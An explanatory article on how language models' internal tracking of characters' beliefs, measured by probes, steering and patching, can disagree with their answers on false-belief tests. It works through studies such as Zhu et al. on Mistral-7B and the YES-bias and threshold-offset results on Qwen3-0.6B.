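# When language models' internal tracking of beliefs and their answers about beliefs disagree

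## What belief tests and internal measurements measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, then adding one. Researchers test these models for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. Most of the tests are short stories followed by a question about what a character believes or will do. The model's stated answer is the option it chooses or the text it writes in reply. Other studies examine the numbers inside the model while it processes the story. Internal tracking is information in those numbers that varies with what the character believes, whether or not the model uses it.

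Belief tests and internal measurements can disagree. A model may internally represent a character's belief correctly but answer wrongly, or answer correctly without tracking the character's belief at all. Whether such a model understands beliefs depends partly on what each method measures.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists designed the false-belief task to separate a character's belief from the facts. In the classic version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the ball to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the box" has given the ball's actual location instead of the basket, where Sally last saw it. If Sally had stayed and watched, children would say "in the box" whether they had thought about Sally or only about the ball.

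*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) adapted the task into BigToM, a set of test stories for language models. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker who did not hear the order then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The last sentence of the story has two versions. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief condition and does not see it in the false-belief condition. The model must then say whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. The correct answer is almond milk if she saw the swap and oat milk if she did not.

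Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs inside models, so they needed statements instead of questions. They followed each version of the story with one of two statements about the contents of the pitcher, and gave each combination of story and statement two labels. The protagonist label marks whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label marks whether it is actually true.

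| Condition | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Noor sees the swap) | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| True belief (Noor sees the swap) | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| False belief (Noor does not see it) | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| False belief (Noor does not see it) | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

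In the true-belief rows the oracle and protagonist labels agree, so a measurement on those stories alone could not separate Noor's belief from the facts. Across all four rows the labels are unrelated, and a classifier that had learned only the facts would score 50% on Noor's belief, which is chance. The protagonist label equals the oracle label if Noor saw the swap and is the opposite if she did not, so no weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" can classify all four rows correctly. The best gets three right. This limit matters for the simple classifiers described below.

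BigToM contains many stories with this structure because Gandhi and colleagues built them from a template, with slots for the setting, the character's desire, what the character first perceives and believes, an event that changes the world, and whether the character perceives that event. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing a sentence for each slot, and the researchers combined the sentences from each filled template into 25 conditions, for 5,000 items in all. The question about Noor's milk is a "forward belief" item, which asks what a character believes given what she perceives. "Forward action" items ask what she will do next. "Backward belief" items describe her action and ask what she must have believed. Some control items replace the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play, and others state Noor's initial belief explicitly.

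In BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues count a success on the false-belief version of a story only if the model also passes the true-belief version. This rule matters for the mismatches because a model that missed the swap would answer "oat milk" in both versions, and so be right about the false belief for the wrong reason.

The answer key has limits too. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors, and on the backward-belief items people agreed with the key only 82% of the time in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition. It is also not always clear what a model has answered. In one story that Zhu and colleagues print, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes without his noticing. The correct option, (a), is that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe, and option (b) is that he believes they are crushed. Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose (b)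 and then wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe but that they are actually crushed. Zhu and colleagues list the reply as incorrect, although the sentence after the letter is right.

### Measurements inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a long list of numbers, a vector, to each token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

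new vector = old vector + output of the layer

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so what an early layer adds can persist until a late one. The running sum is called the residual stream, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares to a communication channel between layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, for instance from "does not see" to the end of a later statement about the milk. The numbers that all these parts produce while the model runs on a text are called activations.

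After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For a question with two options, the model's choice depends on the difference between their logits, called the answer margin. Suppose the margin of "oat" over "almond" is −4 when Noor sees the swap and −1 when she does not. The model answers "almond" both times, so it fails the false-belief version, where "oat" is correct. But between the two options, the probability of "oat" is about 2% when she sees the swap and about 27% when she does not, a difference that is lost if only the chosen option is recorded.

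A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. Zhu and colleagues ran the model on a story plus a statement, recorded the activations of every attention head at the final token, and fitted a separate logistic regression for each head:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector x holds the head's activations, w holds a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The output p is the estimated probability that the statement is true according to Noor, or true in fact if the researchers trained the probe on the oracle label. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for statements labeled true and low for those labeled false. Researchers then test the probe's accuracy on stories not used in training. The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the activations. The weights also define a direction in activation space,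 and p gets closer to 1 the further an activation lies along that direction.

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives the words random labels. A probe that learns those just as well reveals little about the model. A probe can also compute the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about probes that recover the right result of a calculation the model got wrong. Such a probe may have found the result in the activations, or it may have found the operands and learned to calculate. In Noor's case, a probe could likewise find "the statement is true" and "Noor did not see" separately and combine them itself. A linear probe can do this only partly, because a weighted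 sum of the two gets at most three of the four rows right, which is still well above chance. A linear probe's failure is just as ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Unlike probing, steering changes the model's activations, by adding a chosen direction to them while the model runs. Zhu and colleagues add α·s·θ to the output of selected attention heads, where θ is the direction (often the weights of a probe), s is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is a chosen strength. They compare the effect with that of adding random directions. If the belief direction changes answers and random ones do not, activity along the belief direction can influence the model's answers. It is less certain whether the model relies on that direction without steering, because strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary text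 would.

Patching takes its replacement activations from a real run. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, for example the two versions of Noor's story, copies the activations of one component from one run into the other, and measures how far the answer moves. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual formula:

effect = (P patched − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

P is the probability of the answer under study, the clean run is the one that produces this answer, and the corrupted run is the one that does not. For example, a model might give "almond" a probability of 0.9 when Noor sees the swap and 0.1 when she does not. If copying one attention head's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the effect is one half, because the increase is half the difference between the two runs.

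### Four combinations of tracking and answer

An internal measurement and a stated answer can combine in four ways. In an invented story, Ines leaves her umbrella in the hall stand and her brother moves it to the car. She is asleep when he moves it in the false-belief version, and watches him in the true-belief version. The table covers the false-belief version, in which the right answer to "Where will Ines look?" is the hall stand.

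| Internal tracking | Stated answer | Invented example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The probe gives "hall stand", and so does the model | Agreement |
| Right | Wrong | The probe gives "hall stand", and the model answers "car" | Tracking without a correct answer |
| Wrong or absent | Right | No probe can tell the two versions apart, and the model answers "hall stand" because it favours the first place in any story | Correct answer without tracking |
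| Wrong or absent | Wrong | No probe can tell the two versions apart, and the model answers "car" because it favours the last place in any story | Failure on both |

Tracking and answers disagree when a model tracks a belief but answers incorrectly, or answers correctly without tracking the belief. BigToM's scoring rule would detect the model that favours the first location, because that model would also answer "hall stand" after Ines had watched the move. The rule would not detect a model that picks the first location whenever the story says someone was asleep, and the last location otherwise.

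*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) sorts the behaviour of AI agents into a similar grid, using factual questions about the agent's situation instead of classifiers. For each combination, it lists a conclusion that the result does not support. For example, answering the questions correctly and then acting wrongly does not show that the fault lies purely in the agent's decision, nor does getting a fact wrong and then acting correctly show that the model took a shortcut. The same caution applies when probes find no internal tracking of beliefs but the model answers correctly, because the tracking may be absent or the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer.

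Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues mention a child who fails a false-belief test only because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A language model that tracks beliefs internally but answers incorrectly is a similar case only if having decodable information counts as having a capacity, which is disputed.

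### From decoding to use

An accurate probe supports the claim that a belief can be decoded from a model's activations. The claim that the model uses the decoded information is stronger, and van Duijn and colleagues call the distance between the two claims the "causal gap" of probing. The gap also appears outside language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from some activations even though patching them had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction at places where probes recovered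 little. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much an activation matters to the output.

Steering, patching and removal test whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. In removal, the experimenter deletes the probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. But the results of these tests are usually averages over many stories, and a direction might influence the model only on the stories it answers correctly. Averages are therefore weak evidence for the strongest claim, that the model uses the belief information on the same item that it answers wrongly.

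Probe accuracy and answer accuracy can together show the minimum number of items on which the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. If a probe is right on 80 of 100 items and the model answers 40 of the same 100 correctly, that minimum is 40. This calculation requires both accuracies to come from the same items, and it should allow for luck, because a probe that guesses between two labels is right half the time. Zhu and colleagues used different items for the two measurements. They ran the probes on stories outside the test set, each with a statement attached and no question, and took the stated answers from test stories with a question and two options.

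A better-matched test probes the trials that the model gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) did this on a task that didn't involve beliefs. On trials where the model had output the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the residual stream after the last layer recovered the correct one with 73.9% accuracy, against about 2% by chance. The paper describes the information as "present but not used", but the probe establishes only that it was present. To find out whether the model used it, an experimenter would have to remove the information on those same trials and measure the change in the answer margin. If the margin moves further from the correct answer, the information had been favoring that answer but was outweighed by something else. If the margin doesn't change, either the model made no use of the information on that item or it holds a second copy that the removal did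 not reach.

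## Decoding beliefs from activations when the answers are wrong

Zhu and colleagues provided the first evidence that a language model can track a character's belief and still answer wrongly. They measured both the internal tracking and the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of Mistral-7B further trained on instructions. They fitted two probes to every attention head, one for the oracle label and one for the protagonist label. Probes on many heads, in all but the earliest layers, predicted the oracle label accurately. For the protagonist label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out data.

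The researchers then asked the model the forward-belief questions from BigToM. It chose the correct option for 95% of the true-belief stories and 33% of the false-belief stories. Random guessing would score about 50% on both, so in false-belief stories the model seems to prefer the wrong option, which matches the facts.

| Mistral-7B-Instruct, forward belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
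| Best head's probe, oracle label | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Best head's probe, protagonist label | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Stated answers | 95% | 33% |

The probe figures in the table are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and validation sets. The best protagonist probe averages 78.3% across both conditions, slightly below the 80% that some heads exceeded in the main experiment. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the highest score on any single split is usually due partly to luck.

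The mismatch is the gap between 76% and 33% on false-belief stories. Mistral's answers were no better on BigToM's other tasks, with 30% correct on false-belief questions about actions and 22% on backward-belief questions. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, another small open model, had similar probe results, but the pattern in its answers was weaker. It scored 73% on true-belief stories and 47%, close to guessing, on false-belief stories. Zhu and colleagues also tested ToMi, an older benchmark of short template stories in which one character moves an object after another has left. Heads that decoded beliefs well on BigToM tended to do so on ToMi too, with a correlation of 0.86. But Mistral answered 64% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly, so how much less accurate the answers are than the probes depends a good deal on the stories and the form of the question.

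van Duijn and colleagues take the two sets of probes to mean that the model keeps the character's perspective apart from its own. The oracle half of that reading is doubtful. In these stories the true statement always describes the later of two states (almond milk, after the swap), so a model could separate true statements from false ones by matching them to whatever the story mentions as the change. That requires no point of view. It may also be why even a tiny model yields the oracle label, as the next experiments found.

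### Model size, fine-tuning and prompts

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on 12 open models from the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters) and the Llama-2 family (7 to 70 billion). Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were chat models, further trained on instructions or human feedback. The researchers probed the residual stream at the final token instead of single attention heads.

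Oracle probes came close to 100% accuracy in the larger models and reached 95% even in the six-layer Pythia-70M. Protagonist probes were less accurate and did best from the intermediate layers onwards. They reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, a model of nearly the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training data, since Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as many tokens.

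Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most. The researchers report gains of up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B. Comparing only the best layer of each model gives Llama-2 gains of 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. The paper also fits curves of accuracy against size, but each Llama-2 curve uses only three models, and almost any smooth curve fits three points well.

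Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 open models on questions about theory of mind and implied meaning, and found that larger models and fine-tuned models also answered more accurately. But a model with a more accurate probe doesn't always give more accurate answers. Llama-2-70B answered 90% of the true-belief questions and 87% of the false-belief questions correctly, which was about as accurate as its best probe. Its chat version had a better probe but answered only 69% and 75% correctly.

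Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompt in four ways to find out how stable the protagonist probes were.

| Variation | Change to the prompt | Protagonist probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading | An extra statement from an unrelated story | Lower in all models |
| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower, against expectation |
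| Initial belief | A sentence giving the character's belief before the change | Higher |

The accuracy of oracle probes stayed high throughout, falling only to around 95% with the misleading statement. The researchers conclude that models represent facts robustly, but that their representations of other people's beliefs are "brittle to prompt variations".

The misleading prompt is a harsh test because of where the probe reads the activations. In the paper's example, the irrelevant sentence ("The water valve is closed") comes after the statement about Noor's milk, and the probe has to recover the label for the earlier statement from activations at the end of the later one. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore occur because the information is at a different position, not because the model lacks it. However, the probe could still recover the oracle label from the same position, so the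 belief information is at least harder to decode there than the factual information.

A sentence stating Noor's initial belief that the pitcher holds oat milk does not by itself reveal the label, because it matches her final belief if she missed the swap and contradicts it if she saw it. The gain suggests that the model tracks a belief more clearly when the story mentions one. Neither the standard probing prompt nor the questions in Zhu and colleagues' test provide that help.

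### What the accuracies imply

A score of 80% on the protagonist label is well above the 50% that a probe would get from the facts alone. But a probe could average 80% by scoring 80% on both true-belief and false-belief items, or by scoring 100% on true-belief items and 60% on false-belief items. The false-belief items are the ones that matter, and 60% on them is not far from guessing.

Zhu and colleagues report accuracy separately for true-belief and false-belief items, and their best attention heads are fairly even across the two. Among the top ten, the head with the largest gap scored 82.9% on true-belief items and 70.5% on false-belief items. These heads do carry information about beliefs that differ from the facts. The 80% for Llama-2-13B is an overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how the two conditions compare.

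The size of the mismatch depends on how the probe's successes overlap with the model's errors. Let p be the share of items on which the probe is right and a the share on which the answer is right. If both come from the same items, then

p − a ≤ share with a right probe and a wrong answer ≤ the smaller of p and 1 − a

(with a lower limit of zero if a exceeds p). For Mistral's false-belief figures, p is 0.76 and a is 0.33, so the mismatch would cover between 43% and 67% of the items. For the true-belief figures, it could cover between 0% and 5%. Pooling the two conditions lowers the minimum to about 14%, because high answer accuracy on true-belief items offsets low accuracy on false-belief items.

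These numbers are lower after allowing for lucky guesses. A probe could reach 76% accuracy by reading the belief on 52% of the items and guessing correctly on half of the other 48%. If the 33% of items that the model answers correctly all fell within that 52%, only about 19% of the items would combine a readable belief with a wrong answer. That is still a sizeable share, but much less than the 43-point gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

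A second adjustment would instead favor the probe. The probe classifies one statement at a time, while the question lets the model compare two options. A fairer comparison would run the probe on both statements for a story and choose the one with the higher score. If the errors on the two statements were independent and normally distributed, a probe with 76% accuracy on single statements would choose correctly about 84% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since both statements follow the same story, so 84% is only an indication that the published probe accuracies may be too low for this comparison.

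### From average gaps to single items

All of these calculations assume that the probe results and the answers come from the same items, but Zhu and colleagues used different stories and prompts for the two. Both sets of stories come from BigToM's templates, so one is unlikely to be far easier than the other. The difference between the prompts is a more serious problem. The probing prompt includes a ready-made statement, which may lead the model to work out whether that statement fits Noor's belief, while the test question may not prompt the model to do this. If so, the information that the probe found would be missing from the run that produced the wrong answer.

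The published comparison therefore establishes a mismatch only in aggregate. Mistral's activations carry belief information on most false-belief stories in one setting, and its answers are mostly wrong in another. There are probably individual stories where the activations carry the belief information and the answer is still wrong, but the comparison doesn't identify any.

Some of the wrong answers also state the right belief. Zhu and colleagues print the 33 false-belief replies, out of 100 test stories, that changed from incorrect to correct when they steered the model. In 13 of them, the model had originally chosen the wrong letter and then written the right belief next to it, as it did with Juan's tomatoes. For example, one reply chose the letter for "the fox has stolen the eggs" and continued that Carlos believes the nest contains eggs. Two more replies picked the wrong letter and then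 described the character as unaware of the change. Counting the 13 as correct based on their wording would raise Mistral's false-belief score from 33% to at least 46%. In these replies, two parts of the stated answer disagree, so we can see without a probe that the model had the right belief available.

Four base models that Bortoletto and colleagues tested may have picked the same answer letter every time. Llama-2-7B, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B each scored exactly 44% on true-belief questions, 44% on false-belief questions and 44% on getting both versions of a story right, on all three BigToM tasks. Four models are unlikely to get identical scores by reasoning about the stories. Always picking the same letter would produce these scores if the correct letter is the same in both versions of a story, as it is in the one story that Zhu and colleagues print in both versions. If that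 explains the scores, the models' wrong answers are not evidence about how they track beliefs. Requiring a model to pass both versions would not catch the problem, because the same letter stays correct when the belief changes.

A cross-tabulation would show how often the mismatch occurs. The experimenter would run the probe on the same prompt the model answers, at the position where the model starts its answer, and record for each story whether the probe is right and whether the answer is right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* comes closest with its probes on error trials, but its task involved no characters. There appears to be no published cross-tabulation for characters' beliefs. Making one would require no new method, since both measurements already exist for the same models.

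Such a table should keep the two conditions apart, include the wording of each reply, and report how often the probe is right on items that the model answers correctly. Suppose the probe is right on 90% of the correctly answered false-belief items and 70% of the wrongly answered ones. Its overall accuracy would be about 77%, close to what Zhu and colleagues found, and the belief would be readable on most errors. If the figures were 100% and 65%, the overall accuracy would be the same, but the probe would be closer to guessing on the items that the model answers wrongly.

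### Whether the probe does the inference

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a wrong answer does not always mean the model failed to determine the truth, because linear classifiers can separate true from false factual statements in the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B. But the classifier, rather than the model, may have worked out the answer, in Noor's case by combining the truth of the statement with whether she saw the swap.

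A linear probe cannot combine those two pieces well. The best weighted sum would get three of the four combinations right, scoring 100% in one condition and 50% in the other. Logistic regression would do worse. On balanced data, each piece by itself is unrelated to the protagonist label, so the best-fitting weight for both is zero and the probe performs at chance.

Mistral's best head, with 80.7% and 76.2%, does not look like either outcome. Zhu and colleagues also tested their top ten heads against a threshold of 75% instead of 50%, and all ten passed. The margin was narrow, though, as the best head scored 78.3%, with an interval from 77.4% to 79.2%. The interval describes variation between random splits of the same data, so it understates how much the result might change with new stories.

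Their joint probe is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. It sorts each item into one of four classes, according to whether the statement is true for the character and whether it is true in fact. The best heads reached 79%, against 25% by guessing. But the four classes correspond exactly to the four combinations of whether the statement is true and whether the character saw the change. A linear classifier with separate weights for each class can identify the combination from those two facts, even if the activations don't combine them into a representation of Noor's belief. Zhu and colleagues also used a small neural network as a nonlinear probe. It was more accurate than the linear probes, but a nonlinear probe can combine the two facts itself.

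Bortoletto and colleagues added two controls. When they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled protagonist labels, accuracy fell to chance for every model. They also reduced the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which the activations vary most, and generally recovered most of the original accuracy from a reduced set. They conclude that the probes capture structured representations rather than accidental patterns in thousands of dimensions.

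Shuffling the labels does little to answer the objection. Once the labels are random, nothing in the training stories predicts the label of a new story, so even a very powerful probe should score about 50% on held-out data. The control can expose a fault in the evaluation, such as unbalanced labels, but it can't show whether the model or the probe worked out Noor's belief, because accuracy would fall to chance in either case. Reducing the dimensions rules out a probe that needs thousands of weights to fit accidents of wording, but a hundred dimensions could easily still contain the two pieces of the inference.

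The comparison between base and chat models is more helpful here. Llama-2-7B and its chat version have the same number of layers and activations per layer, and the researchers used the same sort of probe on both. A more powerful probe therefore cannot explain the 20-point gain, so fine-tuning must have changed the activations. It may have made the model combine what Noor saw with what happened. It may also have made these two pieces of information easier for a linear probe to use, since a transformer's nonlinear layers can produce a usable combination as a by-product.

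The probes may also have memorised their training data. One sign is that protagonist probes scored below 50% in the early layers, which Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They saw the same pattern when they reproduced the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose published code had raised all accuracies below 50% to 50%. When Bortoletto and colleagues cut training to fewer than ten iterations in Llama-2-7B-chat, the probes performed at chance.

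The design of the stories is a likely explanation. Changing "sees" to "does not see" flips the protagonist label, and so does swapping the statement. If a random split puts one version of a story in the validation set and its near-copies in the training set, a probe that has memorised wording will tend to give the held-out version the wrong label. Memorising would therefore lower protagonist accuracy, which makes the good scores in the middle layers more impressive. It could raise oracle accuracy, because the oracle label stays the same whether or not Noor sees the swap. Some of the gap between 98% and 78% may come from this asymmetry rather than from how well the model represents facts and beliefs.

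A stronger control would specify a rival explanation and calculate what a probe should find if it were true. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this for a different kind of belief, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a random process. The rival explanation is that the model represents only its predictions of the next token. Across 40 processes, the probes' advantage over controls based on this explanation followed the theoretically predicted advantage. In one process, the two hypotheses were linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could distinguish them. For Noor, the matching control would be a probe with access only to whether the statement is true and what she saw. That probe's accuracy could replace 50% as the baseline.

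A probe may also pick up some other property that correlates with the label. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. After a story in which Noor misses the swap, "the pitcher contains oat milk" might just be the more expected continuation of "Belief:". This would still count as internal tracking, since the expectation varies with what Noor believes, but it would not show that the model attributes the belief to her in a form it can use for other questions.

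### Newer models

Similar gaps appear in more recent models that process both images and text. In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) built a grid world where two agents hold levers that open gates and a third has to pass through both gates. The models saw four to eight frames of each episode. The relevant event happens within an agent's field of view in the true-belief condition and outside it in the false-belief condition. The belief question is whether the agent sees the event.

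| Model | Probe accuracy | Answers, true belief | Answers, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81.5% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.5% | 79.3% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 78.1% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.3% | 89.3% | 2.0% |

InternVL2.5 has one of the best probes but gives almost no correct answers in the false-belief condition. The models answered the belief question correctly when the event happened in the agent's view and when it never happened, but failed when it happened out of the agent's view. Their answers thus matched whether the event took place. Yet when asked whether the agent knows that the event occurred, the same models mostly answered correctly in both conditions. Information about the agent's view was evidently available for that question but did not determine their answers to the belief question.

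The probe's task here is easier than in Zhu and colleagues' stories because it only has to recover whether the agent saw something. That is one part of the inference about Noor, and it does not have to be combined with the state of the world. The study used a random-label control, which has the same limits as before, and ran the probes and the questions on separate halves of the data. It also reports an aggregate mismatch.

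Some recent probe results match the models' answers. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) trained a probe on each attention head of multimodal models and found the clearest signals in the middle layers for questions about people's goals, which the models also answered well.

These are all small open models. For stronger models, answer scores alone limit how often the mismatch can occur. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the false-belief questions in BigToM's forward-belief task, according to the scores that Zhu and colleagues list, so it could track the belief but answer wrongly on at most 2% of those items. Its false-belief scores were lower on questions about actions (81%) and on backward-belief questions (53%), so the mismatch could be more common there. People often disagreed with the answer key on the backward-belief items, however, so some of the wrong answers on those items are due to the questions.

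## How a computed verdict can be lost before the answer

Zhu and colleagues compared probes on individual attention heads with the option Mistral chose. Several steps lie between those two measurements, and information about a character's belief can be lost at any of them.

A token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the rescaled vector from the last layer, with separate weights w for every token. The answer margin m in Noor's story is therefore:

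m = logit("oat") − logit("almond") = (w_oat − w_almond)·h

This makes the margin a linear readout of the activations, like a probe, but its weights come from the model's own training. If the model is limited to the two words, it picks "oat" when m is above zero and "almond" when m is below zero, but if it can write freely, it may begin with another word.

Information about Noor's belief can be lost on this path in three ways. It may be present in the activations but in a direction that doesn't affect the margin. The margin may vary with her belief but always stay on the same side of zero. Or the margin may be right but the written reply may not match it.

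### Six margins with the same answer

A constant preference for one answer can by itself hide a correct ranking. The margins below are invented. Each is the logit of the old state (oat milk, ripe tomatoes, umbrella in the hall stand) minus the logit of the new one (almond milk, crushed tomatoes, umbrella in the car).

| Story and condition | Right answer | Margin | Answer, cut-off at 0 | Answer, cut-off at −2.5 |
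|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor, false belief | Old | −1.0 | New | Old |
| Ines, false belief | Old | −1.4 | New | Old |
| Juan, false belief | Old | −2.0 | New | Old |
| Noor, true belief | New | −3.0 | New | New |
| Ines, true belief | New | −3.6 | New | New |
| Juan, true belief | New | −4.0 | New | New |

All six margins are negative, so the model answers with the new state every time. It scores 100% on true beliefs and 0% on false ones. But every false-belief margin is higher than every true-belief margin, and a cut-off at −2.5 would classify all six correctly. The threshold offset is the constant shift of the margins away from zero. Here the average margin is −2.5, about 2.2 standard deviations below zero.

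Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind has a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the table, all nine pairs of a false-belief and a true-belief case are in the right order, so the AUC is 1 even though the accuracy is 50%.

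### Probabilities instead of replies

The practice of comparing a model's scores with its replies goes back to Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). Linguists were already using word probabilities to test models' grammatical knowledge. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a model that handles agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Others had begun asking models questions about sentences, and some drew strong conclusions from the poor replies. Hu and Levy used both methods on the same material, with six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families.

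In four experiments, Hu and Levy had language models predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words, judge whether a single sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared probabilities read directly from the model with results from three styles of prompt. The direct measurement nearly always did best, with exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5 model on word prediction. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and they suggest this as a basis for separating competence from performance in language models.

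One of Hu and Levy's results fits the idea of a threshold offset. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when they compared two sentences than when they answered Yes or No about one. A model biased towards Yes will accept bad sentences when it judges them one at a time, but that bias doesn't favour either sentence when it compares two. Hu and Levy did not test this explanation, and seeing both sentences may help for other reasons.

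Using a model's probabilities instead of its written answer doesn't remove a bias towards one answer if the researcher then applies a cut-off at zero. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) scores false-belief stories this way, using the log-odds of an object's start location over its end location. The models were more accurate when the character should know where the object was, but a bias towards the end location would also produce this result.

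### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured the probe, the margin and the answer on the same items. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions followed. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, usually a switch between positive and negative.

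The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers produced with fixed rules, and changing the order of the options made no difference.

A linear probe on the model's 18th layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 argument structures, each written out in 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure it had not been trained on. The model's answer margin, its score for YES minus its score for NO, reached an AUC of 0.887 without any training. But the margin was positive on every problem, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model favored YES even when the conclusion was invalid.

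Villuri and colleagues then fitted only a new cut-off for the margin on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the misplaced cut-off accounts for about 31 of the 40 points between the probe and the answers. Placing the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0%, and this requires no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

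Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the order of the problems stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.79), and accuracy rose to about 81%. The examples seem mainly to have moved the offset rather than taught the model to judge arguments. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning probably adds some computation.

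The offset also explains much of the effect of wording on accuracy. The researchers tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The AUC of the margin varied much less. A cut-off fitted for one phrasing worked only partly for another, because each phrasing has its own offset. The offset does not come from training the model to please users, since the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, trained only to predict text, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

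However, the probe's 0.964 overstates how well the model judges arguments. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because a negated conclusion often sounds implausible by itself. The evidence is better for false conclusions that keep the same words but swap the roles of two things. For these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

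### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues use the AUCs of the probe and the margin to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about the right verdict.

| Diagnosis | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new cut-off, or a prompt that moves the offset |
| Misalignment | High | Near 0.5 | Only access to the activations |
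| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

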